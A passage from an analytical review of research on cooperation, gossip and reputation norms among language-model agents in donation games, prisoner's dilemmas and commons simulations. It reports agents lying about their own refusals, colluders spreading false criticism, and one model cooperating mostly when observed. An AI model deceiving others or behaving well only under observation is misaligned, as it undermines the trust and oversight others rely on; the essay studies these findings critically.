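With a known last round, six of the eight models gave in at most 2% of encounters even though the log was there. GPT-4o Mini carried on almost as before, and LLaMA 4 Maverick gave about half the time. (The published rate for GPT-4o Mini with a known end and *no* log, 0.23, is evidently a mistake. The entire row repeats the one for the prisoner's dilemma, and its average payoff is about twice what that rate would produce in the donation game.)

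The collapse matches the theory, but in an earlier version of the paper, Zhu and colleagues explain that the main experiments gave agents descriptions of how to find an equilibrium. For games with a known end, the prompt includes the instruction to "use backward induction", which is the theory's own argument for why cooperation collapses. The published tests without these hints cover only games with no known end, so it is unclear how many of the models would have stopped giving without them.

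Without the hints, DeepSeek in thinking mode and o4-mini donated in every encounter of the open-ended donation game, so they did not need the hints to cooperate. Kimi-K2 apparently did, since its cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 70% to 14% without them. That drop is hard to reconcile with the claim by Zhu and colleagues that removing the hints made no significant difference.

The results for different discount factors (γ) are better evidence. At γ = 0.1, where giving is not in an agent's interest, DeepSeek in thinking mode never gave, o4-mini gave in 1% of encounters and Qwen3 in 4%. At γ = 0.5, where giving is in an agent's interest, the rates were 80%, 97% and 36%. Other models did not follow this pattern. LLaMA 4 Maverick gave in 24% of encounters at γ = 0.1, 1% at 0.5 and 94% at 0.99.

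GPT-4o Mini gave every time at both lower discount factors. It also gave in 96% of encounters when the last round was known, but in only 36% when there was no log. So it responds strongly to the presence of a log, but hardly at all to whether a reputation is worth having. Training may have given it a habit of behaving well when observed.

The agents' written reasons sometimes include the calculation. At γ = 0.5, a DeepSeek donor correctly put the value of cooperating at about 2 points, but it put the value of defecting at about −0.333. That second figure is right only for an agent that keeps giving after it has lost its reputation and receives nothing in return. Such an agent would do better to stop giving, which would make defecting worth 0, but the donor still reached the right decision.

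Zhu and colleagues conclude from results like these that reasoning models cooperate when they gain from it, while chat models often cooperate even when they don't. The grouping is doubtful because the paper counts Kimi-K2-Instruct and Qwen3-235B-Instruct as reasoning models, although "instruct" usually means that a model answers without reasoning at length first.

DeepSeek-V3.1 allows a cleaner comparison of thinking and non-thinking modes, because the same model ran in both. The modes differed little in the donation game. With the log, they gave in 100% and 94% of encounters when the game had no known end, and neither ever gave when the end was known. Thinking helped more at γ = 0.1, where the non-thinking mode still gave in 27% of encounters, and in the prisoner's dilemma, where the non-thinking mode cooperated only 68% of the time. Thinking seems to make this model more consistent, but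 the model responds to incentives even without it.

### What the agents write about each other

A norm requires both regular behaviour and disapproval of breaches. In the donation game, both chat models and the models classed as reasoning models praised nearly every gift. After a refusal to give, 74.5% of messages from the reasoning models were criticism, while 77.3% of those from the chat models were neutral. Zhu and colleagues infer that reasoning models use gossip more actively to deter defection.

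But a model contributes to these figures only when its agents refuse, and DeepSeek in thinking mode never refused. Calculating from the published rates, we find that Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 account for 103 of the 106 refusals in the first group, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for 57 of the 75 in the second. The contrast is therefore mostly between two instruct models and one chat model, so we can learn almost nothing about reasoning from it.

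A test with a planted defector compares the models more fairly, because every model had to comment on about the same number of refusals. In that test, the reasoning group chose criticism 92.2% of the time, and the chat models also used mostly negative tones. A DeepSeek agent wrote that the defector's behaviour had to be "harshly criticized to discourage future exploitation". An agent that reads this learns about both the defector and how the group's members react to refusals in general.

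Disapproval was weaker in the prisoner's dilemma, where only 43% of the reasoning group's messages about defections and 38% of the chat models' were negative. The rest were neutral or praised the defection. The writers may have thought some defections were fair, either because both partners defected, which can happen when they choose at the same time, or because the partner had a bad record. The published figures group messages only by the act, so they cannot show whether this was the case.

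The agents' private reflections suggest how their expectations come to match. An o4-mini donor gave because it expected to lose future donations if it defected. The recipient, Emma, then decided that praising the gift "supports a norm of generosity" and expected to benefit from that norm. Agents that refused to give usually overlooked the log. A Gemini donor, for example, saw "no mechanism for future retaliation or reward" and kept its point.

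These texts may not show why a model made its choice, since it can produce a plausible reason for a decision it would have made anyway. Zhu and colleagues also ran the donation game without storing reflections. DeepSeek in thinking mode and o4-mini gave about as often as before, Gemini's rate of giving rose from 60% to 98%, and those of Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 fell to zero. Cooperation in most of these groups evidently does not depend on rereading past reflections.

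### Words and digits

A written judgement may help because it explains why an act was good or bad, or simply because every reader knows what praise and criticism mean. To separate these possibilities, Zhu and colleagues replaced the written judgement with a single digit, 0 or 1. In one version, all agents knew that 1 was positive and 0 negative. In the other, nobody had told them what the digits meant.

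| Model | Written messages | Digits with an agreed meaning | Digits without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking mode | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| o4-mini | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, non-thinking mode | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
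| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.26 |

Average giving fell from 86% with written messages to 43% with unexplained digits. One o4-mini donor refused to give because the signals "are uninterpreted and cannot enforce reciprocity". Its recipient sent a 0, as the obvious convention would suggest. So both agents could probably guess what the digits meant, but the donor could not be sure others would read them the same way, and a signal helps a donor only if later donors act on it.

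One sentence assigning a meaning to each digit brought average giving back up to 77%, recovering about four fifths of the drop. Zhu and colleagues conclude that digits cannot fully replace written gossip, because four models still gave less with agreed digits than with messages. But the gap for each of those four is at most slightly more than one standard error, so it could easily be chance. The experiment gives good evidence that agents need a shared understanding of what a judgement means, but only weak evidence that they need reasons or context.

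Context might matter more in a harder test, where more agents refuse. A single digit cannot distinguish a justified refusal from an unjustified one, but this makes little difference in a group where hardly anyone refuses.

Groups had the most to work out for themselves in the version of ALIGN without an agreed meaning. Each agent had only a few encounters in which to do this, and most groups failed.

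### Defectors and liars

Zhu and colleagues also included an agent that always defects and never writes anything. In the donation game, DeepSeek agents in thinking mode helped this defector in 22% of encounters, o4-mini agents in 31% and agents on the other models in 0% to 19%, according to the earlier version of the paper.

Giving to the defector 22% of the time is close to the best that a group could do. The defector is a recipient about four times, and if it receives before it has had a turn to give, nobody yet has a reason to refuse it, so one gift in four is unavoidable. At 22%, the defector earns about 4.4 points, compared with 16 for a member of a group in which everyone gives. The log was clearly effective in this test, since donors who had never met the defector refused it because of what others had written.

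In the prisoner's dilemma, some groups cooperated with the defector more often than their ordinary members cooperated with each other. DeepSeek agents in non-thinking mode cooperated with the defector every time but with each other only 68% of the time, and for Gemini the rates were 50% and 23%. The rates for ordinary members come from separate runs without a defector, so they don't show whether ordinary members kept cooperating with each other while the defector was present, although Zhu and colleagues claim that they did.

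The test is also easier than it seems because this defector, unlike B in the example of the four agents, never reports a donor that refuses it. The refusal is therefore not recorded in the log, and the donor faces no penalty for it.

A harder test includes two colluders that always defect, praise each other and publish false criticism of everyone else. Under most of the models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the colluders. Zhu and colleagues explain that capable agents compare the public reports with their own experience and discount false criticism. However, they report only the gap between the two groups, so the ordinary agents could still have earned much less than they would have without the colluders.

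Ordinary agents also published false reports without being told to. A Gemini recipient praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had just refused. A Qwen3 recipient received a gift, reported a refusal and advised future agents to withhold cooperation from the donor. These two reports may well have been mistakes, but the incentives do not prevent false reports, and even a mistaken report of refusal harms the donor if other agents believe it. In a summary for general readers, Zhu and colleagues warn that systems of this kind need safeguards against false gossip and unfair exclusion.

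The most damaging change was to let donors report on themselves. Recipients still published their own messages, so the log would normally also contain a message contradicting a donor's lie. DeepSeek in thinking mode gave every time and always reported truthfully, and o4-mini came close. But giving fell from 94% to 15% among LLaMA 4 Maverick donors, from 73% to 22% among Kimi-K2 donors and from 69% to zero among Qwen3 donors. LLaMA donors reported truthfully in only 15% of encounters, which suggests that they lied about nearly every refusal.

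One Qwen3 donor expected its recipient to expose the lie but thought that "future agents may weigh conflicting reports uncertainly". Average giving across the eight models was 58%, compared with 86% when only recipients could write. Zhu and colleagues present this as evidence of robustness because most models still cooperated. The drop also suggests a risk for public logs such as ERC-8004's, where agents can reply to reviews of themselves.

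### What the agents knew before anyone had written

DeepSeek agents in thinking mode gave in every encounter when they had the log and in none when they didn't. They gave even in the first encounters, when the log was still empty, so the first donors cannot have learned a norm from other agents' judgements. They gave because they expected other agents to judge them and already had an idea of what those judgements would be.

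The agents got part of this idea from the prompt. In the groups with a log, donors read that the recipient will publish a message that is "permanently logged and visible to all future agents", and that "future agents may condition their behavior on past messages". This is close to a statement of the theory of indirect reciprocity. In the groups without a log, donors read that no message will follow. The two conditions therefore differ in what the agents read about the game as well as in whether a log exists.

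The announcement may even matter more than the information. Donors can see how many points their recipient holds, with or without a log, and they know how many points everyone started with. Each gift received adds 5 points and each gift made subtracts 1. Since each agent is a donor at most four times, its holdings reveal exactly how often it has given. For example, an agent that began with 10 points and now has 13 must have received one gift and made two. The groups without a log therefore also had a crude public record of generosity, but their agents don't seem to have used it.

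An experimenter could separate the two influences by announcing a log and then leaving it empty, or filling it with messages from a different game. If giving stays high, the announcement alone is enough to sustain it. None of the variations Zhu and colleagues report includes this test, though it would be simple to add because they have published their code.

They do state that the agents' objective "does not prescribe cooperation, reputation tracking, or norm-following behavior". That is true of the objective itself, but another part of the prompt invites recipients to "track the past behavior of your current donor to judge their trustworthiness". The designers also chose the five tones. Three of them are negative, and the prompt defines each one, so disapproval was available as a standard response from the start and the agents did not have to invent the practice of judging one another.

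Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that language models may already hold human-like assumptions about reputation, punishment and politeness, and that the cooperation they observed may partly depend on these. They suggest training agents to develop their own shared signals. The results with unexplained digits indicate that this would be much harder.

ALIGN also provides little evidence about whether a norm would last. The agents believe the game continues indefinitely, but it stops after 36 encounters, one for each possible pair among nine agents. Each agent therefore plays eight times, four as donor and four as recipient. The published payoffs confirm this. If everyone gives, an agent that alternates roles over eight turns earns 15.33 points if it starts as a donor and 15.57 if it starts as a recipient, and the reported average is 15.44.

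ALIGN stops after eight encounters, too few to show the slow failures that the theory predicts. Under image scoring, for instance, occasional mistakes take dozens of rounds to do serious damage, so a group using this rule could still look almost perfectly cooperative when the game ends. A longer game would also produce more refusals to cooperate with agents who have bad records, and the messages about those refusals would show which assessment rule the agents apply.

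## Simulations with scores, histories and punishments

In ALIGN, donors read what other agents thought of a recipient. In other simulations, agents see only what a recipient did, keep private opinions of one another, vote on a rule, or pay to punish. Comparing these designs helps separate the effect of a record from those of the sanction and the model.

### A history without verdicts

Agents in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) get a record of past gifts but cannot comment on them. Twelve agents start with 10 units each and play a donation game for twelve rounds. They alternate between donor and recipient and never meet the same partner twice. A donor gives any number of their units, and the recipient gets twice that number.

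Before choosing, the donor sees a short chain of past gifts. If its partner is A, the donor learns the share of its units that A gave to B in the previous round, the share B gave to C in the round before, and the share C gave before that. The simulation supplies these figures, so no agent can lie about them or leave them out.

After the last round, the six agents with the most units survive and six new ones replace the rest. The newcomers read the survivors' strategies and scores, then each writes its own one-sentence strategy. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this for ten generations, with five runs for each of three models from 2024. Selection makes generosity riskier than in ALIGN, because a donor that gives up 1 unit adds 2 units to the score of an agent it must outscore to survive.

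Over the generations, giving rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and fell among GPT-4o agents. In several Gemini 1.5 Flash runs, it rose and then fell sharply. Between the first and tenth generations, the opening gift in the example strategies rose from 40% to 62% of the donor's units for Claude and fell from 20% to 6% for GPT-4o.

Vallinder and Hughes measure cooperation by the agents' final holdings, which exaggerate differences in giving because the gains compound. Agents finish with an average of about 394 units if donors always give half their units, about 5,400 if they give 80%, and 30,720 if they give everything.

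Even Claude failed to build cooperation in two of its five runs. First-generation giving averaged 44% and 47% in those runs, and 50%, 53% and 54% in the three that succeeded. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population that starts below some threshold will end up in mutual defection. The theory allows for such tipping points, but five runs are weak evidence of one. Even if early giving had no influence, the two failed runs would have the two lowest starting averages one time in ten. The ten further Claude runs in the paper's supplement would allow a better test.

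The rise under Claude may also come from how Claude rewrites strategies rather than from which agents survive. Each newcomer modifies the survivors' advice, and Claude may tend to make a strategy more generous whenever it rewrites one. In the best Claude run, newcomers often gave more than the survivors did, and selection favoured generous agents in six of the ten generations, hardly more than chance would produce. In the best GPT-4o run, newcomers often gave less than the survivors. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they have not ruled out this explanation. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) also notes that it has not been ruled out, and adds a condition without selection to its own experiment.

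Selection by earnings doesn't reliably favour cooperation among newer models either. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini in three group dilemmas, where simulated users copy the setups that earn their peers the most. Larger groups became mostly selfish and did badly in all three games. In groups of four, competition between groups partly restored cooperation in two of the games.

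To test the effect of the record, Vallinder and Hughes shortened the chain of past gifts that donors saw from three to one. Cooperation among Claude agents then grew less, and Gemini's modest gains disappeared. The longer chain might help donors recognise a justified refusal by showing whether the agent who was refused deserved a gift. Or it might just give donors a better idea of how generous the population is.

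The example strategy from Claude's tenth generation fits the second explanation better. It sets the donor's gift at 76% of A's rate plus 19% of B's and 5% of C's, plus 19 percentage points. Suppose A gave B 30% and C had given 50%. The donor gives A about 61% if B had given C 90%, but about 46% if B had given 10%. A therefore receives less for having met a stingy partner, whereas simple standing and stern judging would treat A more leniently in that case. This is the strategy of one randomly chosen agent, but it shows that agents can use information about a partner's partner without having a norm of justified refusal.

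### Private reputations and the choice of partners

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes RepuNet, a system with no shared log. Each of its twenty agents keeps its own file of reputations, which covers itself and every agent it has met or heard about. Each reputation consists of a short description and a score from −1 to 1.

After an encounter in RepuNet, an agent updates its opinions of its partner and itself and decides whether to link to that partner for future games. It may also gossip about the partner to one other agent. The listener rates the gossip's credibility, partly by the gossiper's reputation, and may cut an existing link to the agent the gossip is about. RepuNet's agents can therefore avoid a bad partner, which ALIGN's donors could not do.

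Ren and colleagues used three settings: a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme, and an investment game in which one agent can break its promise to share the returns. The table shows the rates of cooperation, participation and successful investment over the last five rounds, averaged over five runs with GPT-4o mini.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
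| Reputations and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Keeping reputations made a large difference, but adding gossip made almost none. This probably differs from ALIGN's result because RepuNet's agents, unlike ALIGN's, can meet the same partners again and learn from experience whom to trust. The prisoner's dilemma result also held for two other models. RepuNet raised cooperation from 10% to 95% with Qwen3 Plus and from 25% to 95% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

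It is less clear why reputations helped. The agents without them still had a memory of past encounters, but they were not regularly instructed to turn it into a judgement. The traits to judge are trustworthiness, competence and "pro-sociality" (the inclination to help and cooperate), and agents apply the same standard to themselves after every encounter. RepuNet therefore supplies a standard of good conduct as well as a way to record conduct, and the frequent reminders of that standard might raise cooperation on their own.

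Ren and colleagues also illustrate how the links between agents changed, using one run of five in each setting. With RepuNet, agents with good reputations formed dense clusters and left those with bad reputations at the edges. In the investment game, one cluster eventually included every agent with a good reputation. Without RepuNet, agents in that game formed loose groups that later fell apart, while those in the energy-saving setting linked to almost anyone. Ren and colleagues didn't test a version with reputations but no choice of partner, so the results can't show how much of the cooperation came from the threat of isolation.

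An obvious objection is that half the agents were altruistic from the start. Their descriptions call ten of them "altruistic and cooperative" and the other ten "rational and self-interested". But this can't explain the results in the prisoner's dilemma. Even if the altruists always cooperated, the others must have cooperated about 86% of the time to bring the average to 93%. Without RepuNet, the average of 9% means that the altruists themselves cooperated at most 18% of the time. (Both figures assume that the average gives every agent equal weight.)

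The objection does limit what RepuNet shows about how cooperation begins. The ten willing cooperators give the other agents a reason to build a good reputation, and a group without any such cooperators might never start cooperating. In the energy-saving setting, one altruist is even described as eager to explore enrolling in the programme. Zhu and colleagues present ALIGN, whose agents are all self-interested, as filling this gap.

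Ren and colleagues also report that agents, unlike people, prefer to share positive gossip. They ran a sentiment classifier on the messages from the energy-saving setting and found that about 90% were positive. But about 85% of agents were taking part in the programme by the end, so most of the gossip probably concerned conduct the group approved of. Showing a preference would require comparing how often agents pass on good acts and bad ones. ALIGN came closer to such a test by planting a defector, and most models responded with criticism.

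### A rule that the group votes on

In all these games, the agents know the payoff of each choice, and they may recognise the game from their training. *CoopEval* (2026) found that models performed best in the prisoner's dilemma and suggests this may be because the game is simple or appears often in training data. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this by hiding the payoffs.

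Ten villagers share a lake that can hold 300 fish. Each villager chooses a fishing effort between 0 and 1, and its catch is proportional to that effort and to the number of fish in the lake. If *R* fish remain after the catch, the stock grows by *rR*(1 − *R*/300), which is greatest when the lake is half full. The lake can replace at most 45 fish a round with *r* = 0.6, and at most 15 with *r* = 0.2. Villagers don't know these formulas, but the experimenters did give them a reason to care about the outcome, because each villager knows that it must eat a fixed amount and will die if its total falls below zero.

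A villager sees what effort others made and how much they have accumulated. The group makes and enforces its rule in four steps:

1. Each villager proposes a policy for the community in its own words.
2. The villagers vote on the proposals.
3. Every villager reads the winning text before choosing its effort in the next round.
4. Each villager may name one other to fine for breaking the rule or the villager's own standards.

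Villagers judge for themselves, without a formula, whether a neighbour has broken a rule. For example, if a rule limits fishing to "0.6 or lower" but makes an exception for those in need, each villager decides whether a neighbour qualifies for the exception.

The agents' rules became more specific as the game went on. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 villagers first agreed that everyone should fish at full effort. By round 10 they had lowered the limit to 0.6. By round 50 they had a range of 0.6 to 0.65, penalties for leaving it, and a requirement that richer villagers support poorer ones, with two villagers named as priorities. The prompts included voting on a policy and punishing breaches, but not mutual aid. This is better evidence that agents can write the content of a norm than anything in the donation games.

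Gupta and colleagues gave the villagers either altruistic starting maxims, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", or selfish ones, such as "Take as much as you can before others do". In the richer lake, the choice of model explained 28% of the variation in how long groups lasted, compared with 2% for the mix of maxims. DeepSeek-R1 groups often reached the 50-round limit, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 groups typically ended after about 30 rounds. In the poorer lake, altruistic maxims helped the larger models, but the smaller models failed early regardless of their maxims.

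To measure the effect of voting, Gupta and colleagues removed parts of the system for three of the models. Groups that neither voted nor saw their peers' results lasted 16.2 rounds on average. Groups that only saw peers' results lasted 17.6 rounds, and groups that only voted lasted 27.1. Groups that did both lasted about 23 rounds, a figure inferred from the published averages. Voting clearly helped overall, but not for GPT-4o, whose groups lasted only 16.7 rounds with voting alone. Seeing who had earned the most did not help on average, perhaps because the villager who earns the most in the short run is often the one that overfishes.

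These results don't show whether fines helped, because Gupta and colleagues switched off punishment only in a separate simulation with simple programmed agents, where the fish ran out faster without it. Under their listed parameters, agents also lose nothing by punishing others. If the same setting applied to the language-model villagers, they gave up nothing to enforce the rule.

### Paying to punish

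Vallinder and Hughes tested costly punishment in a second version of their game, where a donor could give up some of its units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters and ended up with far fewer units than they did without the option. GPT-4o agents punished in 1.65% of encounters, and their results changed little.

Claude agents became richer on average, but they punished in only 0.06% of encounters. If that figure covers both games played by each generation in all five runs, it amounts to about 4 punishments in 7,200 encounters. So few fines are very unlikely to have changed the agents' behavior directly. The threat of punishment may have been enough, since the donors' prompt includes the reminder that "others may punish you too". Or the runs with punishment may just have had luckier starts, given how much Claude's results varied from run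 to run.

In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod used a simulation called the norms game to study the temptation to leave punishment to others when punishing also harms the punisher. According to *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies*, Axelrod concluded that willingness to punish suppresses cheating at first but then becomes rare, after which cheating returns and the norm collapses. His remedy was a metanorm, under which agents also punish those who fail to punish a cheater.

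Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024), in *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, rebuilt the norms game with seven GPT-4 agents. Each agent either takes a test, for an average of 50 points, or cheats and gets about 30 more. The agents then learn who cheated and discuss the results in turn. A speaker may give up 20 points to take 90 from another agent. The prompt assigns each agent levels of boldness and vengefulness from 1 to 7.

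In two of the ten runs where both traits were high, almost everyone cheated, and agents who punished cheating were themselves punished for disrupting order. In two others, a cheater retaliated against an honest agent that had punished another cheater. Horiguchi and colleagues call the punishment of punishers a type of metanorm, but it is nearly the opposite of Axelrod's, since it protects cheats and discourages enforcement. These runs therefore do not show agents punishing those who fail to punish.

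The rules let the agents fine anyone for any reason, so they worked out this use of punishment themselves. But the experimenters had made them bold and vengeful, and in one of the two runs everybody punished everybody, which could have been indiscriminate fighting as easily as a norm. A later version replaced the numbers with short descriptions of personality that evolved over 40 generations, and its results varied more. Cheating remained common in one of five trials and quickly disappeared in two others. Different histories may have led to different standards, although the trials also began with different personalities.

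The Diner's Dilemma study leaves much less for the agents to work out. In Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, eight agents running on Llama 3 70B eat in two groups of four and split each bill equally. Ordering the expensive meal counts as defection. The prompt gives each agent one of four strategies adapted from Boyd and Richerson:

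- A *cooperator-punisher* orders the cheap meal and punishes those who don't.
- An *easy-going cooperator* orders the cheap meal but never punishes.
- A *reluctant cooperator* orders the expensive meal until someone punishes it, and then cooperates.
- A *moralist* orders the cheap meal and punishes both defectors and those who fail to punish.

The instructions therefore contained both the norm and the metanorm. The agents followed their strategies without error, which shows that the model understood them. A formula, rather than the agents' own choices, also determined how strategies spread. After each meal, it compared an agent's score with that of another agent chosen at random, and an agent 2 points behind adopted the other's strategy with a probability of 88%.

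Warnakulasuriya and colleagues ran six simulations of ten meals each. When they left the size of the penalty to the model, reluctant cooperators took over from both starting mixtures. When they set the cost of punishing at 1 and the penalty at 3 or 6, moralists and cooperator-punishers took over instead. These results agree with Boyd and Richerson's theory, but each combination of starting mixture and penalty had only one run. The simulations also provide little evidence about how agents would arrive at such a norm, since the winning strategies were among the four available.

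### Which differences come from the record

The simulations differ in several respects at once:

| Simulation | What agents could see | Who judged | Sanction | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN (Zhu and colleagues) | All published messages | Recipients, in public | Refusing to give | Giving rose from about 5.5% to 86% in open-ended games |
| Vallinder and Hughes | A chain of up to three past gifts | Each donor, privately | Giving less; fines in one version | Giving rose under Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell under GPT-4o |
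| RepuNet (Ren and colleagues) | Own experience and gossip from others | Each agent, privately | Defecting; cutting links | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was 93%, against 9% without it |
| Shared lake (Gupta and colleagues) | Others' effort and earnings; the group's rule | Each villager, under a rule set by vote | Fines | Voting prolonged survival; the model mattered more than the starting maxims |
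| Norms game (Horiguchi and colleagues) | Who cheated; an open discussion | Any speaker, in public | Fines | Some groups punished cheats, and some punished the punishers |
| Diner's Dilemma (Warnakulasuriya and colleagues) | Who ordered what and who punished | Agents with punishing strategies | Fines | Punishers won when the experimenters set the penalty |

Comparing rows can't isolate the effect of the record, because the game, the models and the sanction also differ. RepuNet's high rate of cooperation, for instance, does not show that private opinions work better than a public log.

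Comparisons within a study are more informative. ALIGN's log, Vallinder and Hughes's longer chain and the voted rule at the lake each improved cooperation in at least some models while the game stayed the same. The evidence for the chain is the most direct, because lengthening it changed little besides what agents knew about past conduct. ALIGN's log came with a description of how others might use it, RepuNet's reputations came with a standard for judging, and the voted rule recorded what the group wanted rather than what anyone had done.

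*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tests separately whether a record makes agents protect their own reputations and whether it makes them respond to the reputations of others. Agents play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against a stranger. To test the first effect, the study tells agents either that their choice will count towards a public score that future opponents can see, or that it will stay anonymous. To test the second, it varies whether the stranger's own score is high, medium or low. The wording of the prompt can also affect the results. In another experiment, a brief reminder to maximise the total payoff over all rounds made several reasoning models more willing to reciprocate, although nothing about the record had changed.

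The record also can't explain why models differ. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o saw the same kind of history under the same rules but moved in opposite directions. The record can't explain the agents' motives either. Anagnou and Salge object that in studies such as Vallinder and Hughes's and Horiguchi's, the experimenters supply the goal and select strategies by their success, so the payoffs largely determine the outcomes. Such experiments show that agents can sustain norms when they have something to gain, but not what the agents would treat as important if nobody had told them.

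## Tests of where the agents' norms come from

If all the agents in a group condemn the same act, they may have developed that standard together, or each may have learned it in training. ALIGN cannot easily separate these explanations, because its prompts mentioned how others might use the log. Researchers can question a model alone, before it has interacted with any group, to find out which norms it already has. They can also give groups a choice that training should leave open and see whether repeated runs end differently.

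### What models approve of on their own

Pires and colleagues questioned 21 models, ranging from Llama 2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. A typical prompt casts the model as an acquaintance of two people, Liam and Mei, with a good or bad opinion of Mei from their last meeting. Mei asks Liam for help, and Liam either helps or doesn't. The model must then give its opinion of Liam in one word, "good" or "bad". Five phrasings, sixteen names and nine versions of the request produce 43,200 prompts, or 10,800 for each of the four combinations of Liam's act and Mei's reputation.

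The share of "good" answers in each combination gives four numbers, which make up the model's assessment rule. The table shows six of the 21.

| Model | Approves of helping a good person | Approves of refusing a good person | Approves of helping a bad person | Approves of refusing a bad person | Nearest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 100% | 0% | 100% | 3% | Image scoring |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 0% | 96% | 14% | Image scoring |
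| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 100% | 69% | Simple standing |
| Grok 2 | 100% | 0% | 72% | 51% | None |
| Gemma 2 27B | 96% | 0% | 46% | 1% | Between image scoring and shunning |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 2% | 27% | 83% | Stern judging |

The models largely agree about how to treat good people. Nineteen of them approved of helping a good person almost every time, and every model except Llama 2 7B approved of refusing to help a good person no more than a quarter of the time. They disagree about bad people, with approval of refusing to help them ranging from 1% to 84%.

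No group influenced these answers, so any standard they reveal came from training or from the wording of the prompt. The other agents in the earlier example would probably approve of D's refusal to help B if all four ran on Llama 3.3 70B, and condemn it if all four ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku. An observer who saw only the two logs might conclude that the groups had developed different norms, even though neither group had developed any.

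Models from the same company can differ too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet approved of refusing to help a bad person 62% of the time, far more often than Claude 3.5 Haiku. But Sonnet often declined to answer, especially when the donor had not helped, so this figure covers only the cases it judged.

The rules also depend on the stakes. Models were almost 40% less likely to approve of refusing a bad person when the request named a concrete need and spelled out the costs and benefits than when it was vague. Changing the names shifted approval by up to nearly 10%. On average, models judged a woman who refused a man more leniently than a man who refused a woman.

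Pires and colleagues then added a single instruction to the prompts of four models. When told to maximise cooperation, all four moved towards image scoring. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, approved of refusing to help a bad person 44% of the time, down from 70%. Image scoring was a poor choice for this goal because, in a group with a shared log, it produces less cooperation than simple standing or stern judging.

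Another instruction was to consider what would happen to cooperation if everyone judged as the model did. With this instruction, Llama 3.1 8B approved of helping a good person only 2% of the time, down from 85%. A developer's prompt is therefore a third possible source of a group's norm, and it can override what the model learned in training.

### How much agreement the rules need

Pires and colleagues tested how these rules would affect cooperation by putting them into the evolutionary model described earlier. Its players stand for people who all consult the same language model and adopt its verdicts. Most of the rules lie between image scoring and simple standing, and when opinions are public, they produce levels of cooperation between those of the two. Llama 3.3 70B's rule does best when opinions are public but fails when they are private. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule, which is close to image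 scoring, is more robust. GPT-4o's rule does worse than its closeness to simple standing would suggest, because GPT-4o approves of one in five refusals to help a good person.

The published results compare no gossip with unlimited gossip, but the equations also cover the cases in between. Suppose everyone judges by stern judging and gives only to those they consider good, with error rates of 1%. The equations then imply the following:

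| Conversations per player | Meetings in which donors give | Players who think well of someone who never gives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| One half | 77% | 22% |
| One | 93% | 7% |
| Unlimited | 97% | 3% |

Without gossip, players who never give have as good a reputation as everybody else and keep what they would have given. Others copy this strategy, and cooperation collapses. After one conversation per player, reputations already distinguish those who give from those who don't. A shared log might therefore sustain cooperation even if agents read only part of it, but agents running on different models may not judge one another by the same rule.

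### Conventions without a log

Questioning models one at a time can't show what interacting in a group adds. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied groups playing the naming game, in which agents earn points by choosing the same name as their partner. The standard group had 24 agents, all running on the same model. In each encounter, two agents each chose one of ten letters, listed in a new random order. Each agent remembered only its own last five encounters. It had no log to read, and its prompt mentioned one partner but no group.

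Groups nevertheless settled on a single letter under all four models. This took about 15 rounds with Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and longer with Llama 2. Groups of 200 Llama 3 agents converged about as fast as groups of 24. Agents can therefore reach a convention using only private memory.

The groups' choice of letter gives more evidence of where conventions come from. In a simpler version with only the letters Q and M, single agents with no memories showed no detectable preference, but groups often favored one. Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly groups held to a convention by adding committed agents, which always chose the other letter.

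| Model | Single agents choosing M first | Groups settling on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 49% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

Flint Ashery and colleagues call the groups' preference for M a collective bias. The evidence for this bias is weak for Claude, since a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Claude's groups were also equally hard to move from either letter, as expected if they had no real preference.

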